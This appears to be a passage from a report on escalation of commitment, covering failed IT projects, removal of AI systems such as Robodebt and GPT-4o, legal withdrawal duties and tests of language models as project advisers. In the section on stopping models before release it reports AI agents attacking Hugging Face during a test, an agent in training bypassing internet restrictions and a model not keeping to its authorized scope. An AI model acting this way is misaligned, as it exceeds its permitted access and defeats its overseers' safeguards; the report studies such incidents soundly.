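If people continue a failing project because stopping would harm them, the organization can reduce that harm. Simonson and Staw found that doing so lowered commitment, as did judging people by how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. Judging the process also avoids rewarding a manager for a lucky result, but it takes more work because someone has to reconstruct what the manager knew at the time.

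The organization also has to treat cancelled projects and failed systems alike. If it forgives managers for cancellations but punishes them for failed systems, they may abandon projects worth finishing, as in the earlier example of career incentives. A manager who has been careless or dishonest should still face consequences, but it may be hard to tell from outside whether that is why a project failed.

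In Denver and London, the people who ended the projects shifted the blame instead of reducing it. Denver officials repeatedly blamed BAE's management and technical skills. Yet the city had ordered many changes to the system, and BAE complained that it could not get into parts of the buildings on the promised dates. Blaming the contractor made it easier for the city to change course but harder to learn from its own part in the failure.

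Rawlins realized the board would need someone to blame. "Don't worry, I'll take the rap for this," he told its members, and he resigned on the day the Exchange announced the cancellation. He says he had been planning to leave at the end of 1993 anyway, so he gave up less by resigning than most executives would have. An organization can't rely on having an executive who is already planning to leave.

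Some organizations instead tell people that project meetings are for "bad news only", to make reporting problems routine. This might weaken the mum effect with little effort. But people who fear for their jobs may report small problems and leave out the one that could end the project.

### Showing what else the organization could do

Cancelling a project is harder to accept when there seems to be nothing to replace it. Rawlins planned what the Exchange would do without Taurus before he asked the board to cancel it. He concluded that the Exchange could keep using Talisman, its system since 1979 for working out who owed what after a trade, and told the board that it was "cheap, cheerful, and it bloody well works." He also began preparing for Crest, a simpler system that could later replace paper settlement. Then he spent several weeks warning the chairman, trusted board members, industry leaders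 and the Bank of England that Taurus might have to end.

The people who together could have stopped Taurus had not previously agreed to do so. Rawlins got their agreement with two consultants' reports, a fallback, a later replacement and a person to blame. Because he used them all at once, we can't tell from this case which mattered most.

An organization can also make alternatives visible routinely through portfolio management, in which it compares current projects with new proposals that need the same money and staff. For the records system, the board would compare the replacement with the repair from the previous section and see that the repair was the better choice.

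The comparison can also mislead managers, because a new proposal has not had time to go wrong and its supporters have reason to make it look good. California's slow replacement of its child support system illustrates why managers should examine an alternative's estimates as closely as the current project's. They should also count the costs that an alternative imposes on others, which Denver did not do.

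### Presenting withdrawal as an action

Another possible remedy is to change how the choice is described, which requires almost no resources. Boards often describe continuing a project as taking action and stopping it as giving up. *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) tested whether these descriptions affect the decision.

All four experiments used Arkes and Blumer's radar story. In it, a company had spent $5 million of an expected $10 million when a competitor launched a better product. Some participants read that the project would close unless they acted to authorize more money. Others read that the company had already set aside the whole budget and that the project would continue unless they acted to stop it. In the last two experiments, a third group read a neutral version. Everyone rated their willingness to continue the project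 from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Continuing is the action | Neutral wording | Stopping is the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, students in Hong Kong | 57 | – | 40 |
| 2, American adults online | 54 | – | 45 |
| 3, American adults online | 50 | 42 | 39 |
| 4, students in Hong Kong | 54 | 47 | 44 |

The fourth experiment's figures were measured after participants imagined how they would feel if their choice succeeded or failed. Across the four experiments, the combined difference between the first and last columns was 0.37 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). If the answers follow a bell curve, there is about a 60 percent chance that a random person for whom continuing was the action would be keener to continue than a random person for whom stopping was the action.

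Feldman and Wong think bad news makes people want to act. In an initial test with 317 Americans, people who read bad news about the project were much more inclined to act than those who read good news. This is the opposite of the preference for the status quo described in the previous section, perhaps because people in the earlier experiments mostly had no recent bad news about what they already had.

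In both experiments that included a neutral version, the people who read it did not answer significantly differently from those who read that stopping was the action. Most of them already understood that stopping would require them to act. So telling a board that withdrawal is an action may not make it more willing to withdraw. Avoiding language that makes continuing sound like the bold choice is more promising, but the evidence for that is also mixed. Answers to such language differed significantly from answers to neutral wording in only one experiment, and only before participants had imagined the outcomes.

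All four experiments used the same story, and the second did not show a significant difference on its own. Feldman and Wong call for tests with other scenarios and real decisions.

Their result also bears on rules that end a project's funding unless the board renews it. Such a rule makes continuing the action, which could make board members more willing to continue. But it also ends the project when they can't agree. Suppose the board can agree on a decision only half the time, and treat the ratings from the third experiment as the percentage chance that it would prefer to continue. A project that continues by default then stops only when the board agrees to stop it, which happens 31 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a project that ends by default. On these assumptions, the default affects the outcome far more than the wording does, for sound projects as well as failing ones.

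### Whether review gates stop projects

Many organizations combine several of these remedies in a review gate, a scheduled point at which a project needs approval to continue. The organization brings in a reviewer, and the board can withhold money. Sony Ericsson had gates, but people there became less willing to question a project as it neared completion. Denver's engineers evaluated BAE's progress in May, August and September 1993 and correctly doubted the schedule. In response, the city changed the opening date but left the system unchanged.

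Public audits often come out too late to affect the decision about a failing project. GAO published its briefing on Denver's baggage system in October 1994, three months after the city had chosen a fallback. The California State Auditor reported on the cost of the state's failed child support system in 1998, after the project was cancelled. Such reports can still help later projects, and officials who expect an audit may act sooner.

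A critical review does not always mean a project should stop. *Early termination of failing projects* cites a 2009 investigation of Amsterdam's North-South metro line, which was heading for a cost overrun of more than 100 percent. The investigators found that the city council should never have approved the line, but work continued. Their finding concerned the original decision, so the council could have accepted it and still been right to finish the line.

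A gate is useful only if it stops failing projects more often than sound ones, and by a wide enough margin. Suppose the organization puts a gate before each $10 million of the $40 million left to spend on the records system, and each gate has a 5 percent chance of stopping a project that would have succeeded. The next table shows the expected value of continuing when the chance of success is 30 percent.

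| Chance that each gate stops a failing project | Expected value of going on |
|---|---|
| No gates | −$10.0 million |
| 5% | −$10.8 million |
| 20% | −$2.7 million |
| 50% | +$7.3 million |

Gates do slight harm if they stop failing and sound projects equally often. The records system becomes worth continuing only if each gate stops a failing project at least 26 percent of the time. The table leaves out the cost of the reviews and assumes that reviewers make a fresh judgment at each gate. Four gates will work little better than one if the same people make the same mistake at each.

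An organization can check its gates by counting how often they stop a project. If 35 percent of its projects are failing, a gate that stops 26 percent of those and 5 percent of the others will stop about 12 in every 100 projects it reviews. Such a gate would have less than a 1 percent chance of letting 50 projects through in a row. An organization whose gates have done so either has unusually healthy projects or has gates that don't stop failing ones.

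## What these biases imply for removing an AI system

A review gate works because an unfinished project needs someone's approval before it gets more money. An AI system already in service, like the old records system, usually needs no such approval. Removing it is a utilization decision, so the experiments on unfinished projects only partly apply.

Researchers have rarely tested whether escalation affects decisions to remove AI systems, so predictions have to come from research on other choices. Most of the cases that could confirm these predictions come from governments, where courts, auditors and journalists leave a record. Many involve automated decision systems, software that helps or replaces human decision-makers. Some of these systems learned from data, while others followed simple rules.

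### A small chance of a very large loss

Imagine an organization whose AI system approves payments and saves it $10 million a year. Removing the system would cost $12 million, mostly for hiring and training staff. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that the system makes an error costing the organization $800 million, so the expected cost of errors is $16 million a year. Over three years:

Value of keeping the system = 3 × ($10 million − $16 million) = −$18 million

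Value of removing it = −$12 million

The organization should remove the system, but this depends on how far ahead it looks, because it pays for removal once and bears the risk every year. The last column of the table gives the yearly chance of the error above which removal is better.

| Years counted | Value of keeping | Value of removing | Chance of error that justifies removal |
|---|---|---|---|
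| 1 | −$6 million | −$12 million | 2.75% |
| 2 | −$12 million | −$12 million | 2.00% |
| 3 | −$18 million | −$12 million | 1.75% |
| 5 | −$30 million | −$12 million | 1.55% |
| 10 | −$60 million | −$12 million | 1.40% |

A manager with an annual budget who looks only one year ahead will keep the system, and a year later the same calculation will give the same answer. Each postponement looks $6 million cheaper than removal, but it has an expected cost of $6 million because the organization will still have to pay for removal later.

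Removal also looks foolish when judged by the most likely outcome. There is a 94 percent chance that the error would not happen within three years, in which case keeping the system would have left the organization $42 million better off. A manager who removes the system will never find out whether the error would have happened.

The 2 percent estimate is the hardest of these figures to check. If the true chance is 1 percent, keeping the system for three years is worth $6 million. If the chance is 2 percent but customers bear half of the $800 million loss, keeping it is also worth $6 million to the organization. An organization can therefore keep a system that does more harm than good even when it estimates the risk correctly.

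### Why quiet years mislead

People treat a rare event differently depending on whether they read its probability or learn it from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave students a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average. Among students who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss. Other students learned the odds by sampling outcomes on a computer, as many times as they liked, before choosing. Only 28 percent of them took the certain loss.

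Most students in the second group took few samples, so many of them saw the large loss less often than its probability implied, or never saw it. They also gave more weight to recent samples. Later experiments have found the same gap, although its size varies with the kind of choice.

The organization with the payment system has an even smaller sample because it sees only one year at a time. After ten years, there is still an 82 percent chance that it has never seen the $800 million error.

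Written warnings may have the opposite effect. Under the prospect theory weighting formula used earlier, people who read that a loss has a 2 percent chance weigh it as if the chance were about 6 percent. A manager might therefore worry too much about the system when it is new and too little after a few quiet years. Two managers might also disagree because one reads risk reports and the other runs the system.

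A year without the error is only weak evidence that the system is safe. Suppose the organization thinks the yearly chance of the error is equally likely to be 1 or 3 percent, which averages 2 percent. After five years without the error, it should lower that average only to 1.95 percent. Managers who instead took those five years to mean that the chance is 1 percent would wrongly conclude that the system is worth keeping. Past years are even weaker evidence if the supplier has since changed the model, or if staff now use the system for something else.

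### Past spending and the cost of removal

The sunk-cost effect should be weaker when an organization rents an AI system. A company that pays a monthly subscription for a chatbot has no large purchase to justify. An organization that paid to train its own model has more spending to justify, though the effect should weaken with time.

An AI system can be expensive to remove even when the subscription is cheap. The organization may have redesigned its procedures around the system and dismissed the people who used to do the work, and the remaining staff may be out of practice. Rebuilding the old procedures is a future cost, so it is a sound reason to hesitate.

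*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms that people considered harmful. Organizations abandoned stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than systems on which other work depended. When courts ruled against algorithms that decided who received benefits, officials had to scramble to replace them, for example by training human assessors.

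A contract can also make it expensive to remove a system. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated welfare system in Indiana that wrongly left thousands of people without food stamps, Medicaid or other benefits. The system did not work as promised, but the company expected the state to keep to the contract, and the dispute became a long court case.

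The cost of removal can rise while an organization hesitates. If former staff retire or forget how to do the work, the cost of removing the payment system might rise by $4 million a year, reaching $24 million in three years. Keeping the system for another three years would then be worth −$18 million, so keeping it would be the better choice over that period, but only because the organization had failed to act earlier. To prevent this, the organization could keep enough people in practice to take over the work, and count their pay as part of the cost of using AI.

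### The promised next version

The completion effect should not apply to a system that is already in use. But suppliers keep releasing new versions of AI systems, and an organization may expect the next version to fix whatever is wrong with the current one. Deciding whether to keep using the system then starts to feel like deciding whether to finish it.

Johnson and colleagues found that many organizations tried to repair an algorithm before abandoning it. Others kept the repaired version. Several hundred American hospitals used Epic's model for predicting sepsis. After independent investigators found flaws in the model, Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and a different definition of sepsis, and recommended training the new version on each hospital's own data.

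Waiting for a new version can be a reasonable choice. Suppose the supplier of the payment system promises that next year's version will cut the yearly chance of the $800 million error from 2 to 0.5 percent. If it does, the organization loses an expected $6 million in the first year and gains an expected $6 million in each of the next two. If it doesn't, the organization loses an expected $18 million over the three years, whether it keeps the system or removes it after the first year. Waiting is better than removing the system now if the promise has more than a 25 percent chance of being true.

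The supplier can make the same promise again next year. As with software that stays 90 percent complete, the organization should trust each new promise less if the earlier ones failed. But it is harder to tell whether an AI system's rare errors have been fixed than whether software is finished. The organization will probably see no error in the first year with either version, so it will learn almost nothing by waiting and needs tests aimed at the fault.

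### Blame, warnings and routine

The evidence for self-justification is mixed, so it only weakly supports the prediction that people who introduced an AI system will be slower to remove it. Career incentives give a clearer reason for delay. The $12 million cost of removing the payment system would appear in this year's accounts, under the name of the manager who approved it, whereas the error might never happen, or might happen after that manager has left.

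An outside supplier could weaken this incentive by giving the manager someone else to blame, as a vendor did in the experiments on reporting bad news. But the supplier has its own reasons to deny the fault and may be the only one able to investigate it.

Warnings about AI are also easier to dismiss because many faults are intermittent. If a system makes a serious mistake in one case out of 1,000, a manager who checks 200 cases has an 82 percent chance of not seeing it. The person who reported the mistake may then seem unreliable. The manager would need to check about 3,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the mistake.

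People outside the organization have even less credibility. Johnson and colleagues describe, for example, a user of Tessa, the chatbot of the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States, who posted about the harmful advice it had given her. The association's head of communications publicly accused her of lying, then withdrew the accusation after other users objected. The association later abandoned the chatbot.

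Tessa's users knew they were talking to software, but people subject to a government algorithm may not know it exists. Johnson and colleagues found that such systems lasted longer than consumer products.

Status quo bias should favor any system that runs by default. But organizations usually have more choices with an AI system than with a half-built IT project, because they can restrict it. Suppose that having staff check the largest payments costs $2 million a year and halves the chance of the $800 million error. Keeping the restricted system for three years would then have an expected value of zero, which is better than either removing it or keeping it unrestricted. People debating whether to switch the system off could overlook this option.

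### Public systems that governments cancelled

Redden and colleagues found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused or cancelled. Thirty-one had gone into use, nine ended after a pilot, and three ended during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition.

In 31 of the 61 cases, a government's doubts about whether the system worked contributed to the decision to cancel it. Criticism from civil society groups contributed in 26 cases, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19, and some cases had more than one of these causes. Among the 31 systems already in use, 17 cancellations involved critical or investigative media coverage, and 18 resulted from a government review or a legal challenge.

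This fits the earlier finding that outsiders often start the process of stopping a failing IT project. However, the researchers found their cases by asking experts and searching public sources, so they would probably have missed a system that an agency quietly switched off. They also looked only at systems that governments had stopped and didn't compare them with similar systems that stayed in use, so the study can't show which conditions make removal more likely.

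Johnson and colleagues did include systems that survived. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms studied, at least in some places, and were still using the other 16. The researchers chose cases that were varied and well documented, so these figures do not mean that 60 percent of campaigns succeed.

Organizations ended most of the 24 by choice. Removal through the courts or government enforcement took much longer, often years. In Arkansas, people whose home care had been cut by an algorithm waited three years for the state to abandon it. In Idaho, lawyers for Medicaid recipients spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement.

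Publicity sometimes worked much faster. Oregon had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted which children were at risk of maltreatment. The state decided to stop using it two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it. A US senator had also asked the state about racial bias, so the story may have mattered mainly because it got someone with power involved.

Organizations dropped chatbots quickly, which fits the prediction that systems with few dependencies are easier to remove. But chatbots are also easy for the public to test, and their mistakes spread quickly on social media. A benefits algorithm hidden from the public has more dependencies, and its mistakes are harder to see, so we cannot tell from these cases how much of the delay in removing it comes from the difficulty of replacing it and how much from secrecy.

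Some governments have stopped using automated systems in time. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a predictive policing system called PRECOBS for four years, commissioned an independent review and then decided not to continue. Michigan, by contrast, used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud for two years despite known problems. Redden and colleagues report that some people went bankrupt or lost their homes because of false accusations. The state stopped using the system for fraud assessments under pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit.

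### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm without machine learning. Its software compared the income people had reported while receiving benefits with their tax records. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the software spread their income evenly over the period and treated the result as what they had earned each fortnight.

Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If they had claimed benefits they were entitled to in the second half, the software could treat those payments as a debt.

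In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, according to the overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, extended it across the country in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot.

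Public criticism was heavy by the end of that year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that the department paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system was operating lawfully, and the department resumed it. The Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

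The Ombudsman's review therefore helped to keep the system running. An outside review is useful only if the reviewer gets the evidence, and the people under review controlled some of it.

Officials continued to withhold bad news. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services advice that cast doubt on the scheme, but the department didn't urgently pass the advice on to the department running the scheme. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that income averaging alone was not a proper legal basis for raising debts. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* says the department running the scheme kept this advice from the Department of Social Services for six weeks.

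The government also avoided a court ruling. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), a government solicitor advised in March 2019 that a woman challenging an A$40,000 debt had a "very good" chance of winning. The department dropped her debt but did not begin winding back the scheme until that November.

Withheld information explains Robodebt better than past spending does. Officials had a budget target to meet, and admitting the scheme was unlawful would have threatened savings they had already promised. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023) reports that the government planned for the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

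For years, the people charged with false debts bore much of the cost. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from about 381,000 people. Until it had to repay them, each payment it wrongly collected made the scheme look more successful. The Post Office's accounts hid the cost of Horizon in much the same way.

The Australian Public Service Commission found that almost all the officials it investigated had failed to challenge the status quo as concerns emerged. This resembles status quo bias, but officials may also have kept quiet out of loyalty to ministers or fear for their careers.

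Renée Leon became head of the Department of Human Services in September 2017. According to a passage from the Royal Commission's report that the government services minister, Bill Shorten, read out, she was the first to take steps to end the scheme. She had not been in charge when it started, which fits the idea that newcomers find it easier to stop a failing project. Even so, the scheme continued for two years after she arrived.

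Organizations can decide faster when losses appear in their own accounts. The property company Zillow bought houses to resell, using an algorithm to estimate their resale prices. In 2021 the algorithm failed to keep up with a changing market. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Zillow lost an average of $25,000 on each house it sold in the fourth quarter and wrote down $881 million. That November, the company announced it would close the business. It acted too late to avoid a huge loss, but it could measure the algorithm's errors every time it sold a house, whereas the people who paid for Robodebt's errors had to prove them one by one.

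### Bringing back GPT-4o

Users can also resist the removal of an AI system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, which tended to flatter and agree with them. After they protested, OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says the company changed course within 24 hours, while Fortune (2026) says it announced the reversal a few days after GPT-5's launch.

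Nobody had to finish or repair GPT-4o, and OpenAI had a newer model to replace it, so neither past spending nor closeness to completion explains well why OpenAI reversed the removal. Users felt the loss of something they already had, as people do in experiments on the status quo, and paying customers could threaten to leave. Users may also have been right that GPT-4o suited them better.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026. Users protested this time too, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure probably understates how many people wanted it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

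OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o more slowly where other work depended on it. Business and education customers could use it in their customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3, and software developers could still build on it through OpenAI's programming interface, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI attributed the final removal to low use and better replacements, so this is not a clear case of a company withdrawing a harmful system. It does suggest that users resist a gradual withdrawal less effectively than a sudden one, because a large group lost the model at once in August, while most had spent six months using something else by February.

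### Stopping a model before its release

A company can stop a new model more easily than one already in use, because no customers rely on the new one yet. OpenAI did so several times in 2026. In July, its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

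On September 20, an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

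These decisions are evidence against the prediction that companies will always continue after spending heavily on a model. OpenAI stopped work despite the money already spent and the revenue it might lose. But a two-week pause is much cheaper than abandoning a model, and the company already had GPT-6 Astra to sell when it shelved the next version.

The August restart is harder to judge. Another incident about three weeks later suggests that the safeguards were still inadequate, but whether the restart was escalation depends on what reason OpenAI had in August to think they would work.

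Anthropic, another AI developer, weakened a stopping condition it had set for itself. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in the version that took effect in February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

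As with targets in IT projects, the people who set the limit were able to change it. One forward-looking argument for the change is that a pause might make nobody safer if a competitor with weaker safeguards would take the lead. But every developer can use this argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

Even without the old pledge, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A written commitment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a pause, but without one, outsiders have less to hold the company to.

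None of these pauses shows how a developer would treat a dangerous model that millions of people were already using. The GPT-4o case suggests that customers would object to its removal, and the benefits cases suggest that organizations built around the model would need time to replace it.

### Legal duties to withdraw a system

A law or rule can set a stopping condition before an organization has a particular system to defend. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and public benefits. A supplier with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. An organization using a system must suspend its use if there is reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppliers must also design the system so that a person can safely halt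 it.

These duties could help with two of the causes described earlier. A manager could point to the law instead of taking personal responsibility for the removal, and a warning would be harder to ignore once it created a legal obligation. But someone inside the organization still has to decide that there is reason to act, and a manager who benefits from delay can argue that there isn't.

The high-risk duties have not yet been tested in practice. European lawmakers postponed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

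In 2024, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to stop using AI that affected people's rights or safety if it did not meet minimum standards. A 2025 memorandum replaced that rule but kept a similar duty for "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies until April 2026 to put in place safeguards such as testing, monitoring and human oversight. So far, there is little public evidence that either rule has led agencies to shut down systems.

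An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would seriously impede critical operations. The exception is reasonable because abruptly switching off a system can harm the people who depend on it. But it also makes an agency most likely to get a waiver for the systems it has come to depend on most. A waiver would be safer if it ended on a fixed date and required the agency to prepare a substitute in the meantime.

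The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organizations assign responsibility for deactivating systems that do not perform as intended, and that they safely halt those causing severe harm. Each organization has to decide what counts as severe, so one that follows the framework still needs to set its own stopping condition.

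Governments have used outright bans more often. Michigan's legislature passed a law in 2017 requiring unemployment fraud checks to be done by people, and the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition. Johnson and colleagues found that new bans take far less time and money than challenging systems in court under existing law. A ban is easier to apply because nobody has to prove that a particular system is faulty, but it also removes systems that work.

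Australia's response to Robodebt concentrated on oversight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that agencies publish their algorithms for independent experts to examine. These measures would make faults easier to find, but the recommendations do not specify what evidence should make an agency switch a system off.

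Such a condition has to apply before the worst happens. The organization with the payment system could act on near misses, such as a huge mistaken payment that staff happen to catch, rather than wait for the $800 million error. If there are 20 near misses for every full error, a system with a 2 percent yearly chance of the error has about a 70 percent chance of at least one near miss in three years.

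A system worth keeping, with only a 0.5 percent yearly chance of the error, would still have about a 26 percent chance of a near miss over the same period. The organization should therefore respond to a near miss by restricting and investigating the system, and by setting a date to take it out of service unless someone shows by then that the risk is low enough.

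## AI models as advisers on whether to continue

A manager deciding whether to stop a project or withdraw a system can now consult a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model has no career to protect and did not approve the project, so it might judge more fairly than the people involved. But models learn from human writing and may have picked up human errors of judgment. An organization may also depend on an AI system for evidence about that system's own faults.

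### Staw's exercise with a language model

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports four studies, totaling 6,500 trials, of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. In the first study, the model played the executive in Staw's exercise and divided $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows how much it gave the division that had received the earlier money, with each figure averaged over 500 trials.

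| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model cut funding after bad results, and cut it slightly more when it had made the first choice itself. Staw's students had done the opposite, giving more money to a division that did badly if they had chosen it themselves.

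Barkett and colleagues call this rational, but the best investment is as unclear here as it was for Staw's students. A model that simply favored whichever division had done better lately would produce much the same figures. The two rows also differ in more than responsibility, because the researchers told the responsible model that its job depended on sound judgment and told the other that management had been unhappy with its predecessor.

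In the second study, a vice president who had made the first investment proposed a plan for the next $20 million and asked the model for advice. After bad results, the model endorsed none of the 500 proposals to reinvest in the same division, though the other findings make this less impressive.

| The vice president's plan | Endorsed after bad results | Endorsed after good results |
|---|---|---|
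| Reinvest in the same division | 0% | 5.6% |
| Switch to the other division | 12.6% | 85.8% |

After bad results, the model also rejected most plans to leave the failing division. After good results, it rejected nearly every plan to keep funding the successful one. The paper describes these percentages both as support for the vice president's plan and as support for escalation. When the plan is to switch divisions, supporting it means opposing escalation, so the bottom row is hard to interpret.

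An adviser that objects to nearly everything gives a board almost no information. Suppose the board of the records system puts the chance of success at 50 percent, and its adviser objects to continuing 100 percent of projects that will fail and 94.4 percent of those that will succeed. After an objection, the chance of success is:

(0.5 × 0.944) ÷ (0.5 × 0.944 + 0.5 × 1) = 49 percent

The board should therefore carry on. A warning from the auditor in the earlier example lowered the chance to 20 percent. The model in the study reacted to past results rather than predicting future ones, so its real value as a forecaster could be higher or lower. An organization would have to test it on both healthy and failing projects to find out.

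### Pairs of models and a character under pressure

In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly. They escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2 percent) when they were equal partners, and in 115 of 249 (46.2 percent) when one had the final say and the other only advised.

The averages reported alongside these rates can't be right. The paper gives the average share of money for the consumer products division as 0.992 for equal partners and 0.462 for pairs with one decider, the same numbers as the escalation rates. Together they imply an overall average of 0.728, but the paper gives 0.487. Its statistical test matches the escalation counts, so the mistake is probably in the averages.

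The paper also doesn't state how much money a pair had to give the failing division for the decision to count as escalation. Its discussion even groups this study with the first two as evidence of rational decisions. Anyone relying on the 99.2 percent figure should first check it against the raw data. If the figure is correct, an organization that asks two copies of a model to agree on an answer may get worse advice than from one copy.

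In the fourth study, the model played a vice president who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. It had to divide $50 million between that division and a stronger one, and gave the failing division 69 percent on average.

The researchers had also given this character stock options tied to the failing division, an insecure job, a divorce and a child's college tuition to pay. Under the agency model, someone in that position could gain by funding the division even if the company lost money, so self-interest may explain the result. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers instead compared the answers with an even split. A better test would keep the twenty years of support but remove the stock options and the job insecurity.

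The study's 2,000 trials also produced less varied answers than 2,000 people would. Judging by the paper's quartiles, about half the answers were either 64.61 or 83.60 percent. Running many trials shows how consistently one model answers one prompt, but not how it would answer a different prompt or how another model would answer the same one.

Even so, the result is a reason to write prompts carefully. Businesses often tell a model what role to play, and a model told to act as a project's champion may argue for it, as a person in that role would.

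### Tests on other models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using management decisions from many industries. In the escalation test, each model was given a past decision and evidence that it had been wrong, then asked whether it intended to change the decision. In one version the model had made the decision, and in the other someone else had. Scores could range from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no bias. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.12, and escalation ranked 21st of the 30 biases.

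In the same tests, the models were on average clearly biased toward change, the reverse of status quo bias, and GPT-4o scored −0.43. If newer models share this bias, they might be too quick to recommend replacing a system in service. That would offset the bias of managers who prefer the old system, but it could also lead an organization to start a replacement it shouldn't.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused these tests on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, three models that were already old by then. Sunk cost was not one of the 30 biases that Malberg and colleagues tested, although *CogBias* describes the tests as covering it. The paper also combines several errors of judgment into one score, which therefore does not show how the models respond to past spending.

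In the study, prompts that warned models against using mental shortcuts made answers in this group slightly less accurate than prompts that encouraged them. Telling a model to avoid bias may therefore not improve its advice on a project.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested for the sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The prompts varied in whether they named the psychology experiment or presented it as a routine task, and in whether they used the textbook story or an invented one. Across 12 combinations of these and other conditions, mentioning past spending changed the share of decisions to continue by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

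This was an easy test, because the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective. The model might do worse if it had to work that out from disputed estimates, as a real board does.

The study also shows why famous experiments can mislead researchers. In one classic experiment, people judge the length of lines after others have all given the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83 percent of the time when the prompt named this experiment, and never when it didn't. Barkett and colleagues kept Staw's company, sums of money and dates, so o4-mini may have recognized the exercise. They did not test whether disguising it would change the result.

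Researchers also cannot assume that models will persist with a goal the way people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested this with a game from research on sunk costs, in which players fill fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time. The paper concludes that models seldom choose goals as people do unless researchers use special techniques.

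An AI adviser that has worked on a project for weeks may also behave differently from one that reads a single prompt. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) notes that someone could steer an AI agent toward wrong answers by altering the record of its earlier work. A project team that controls that record could do this by accident if it leaves out its failures.

### How people use the advice

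Researchers have only begun to study whether AI advice changes how long people stay with a failing project, so most of the evidence comes from other decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 prize to keep and how much to give to charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with no one. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did.

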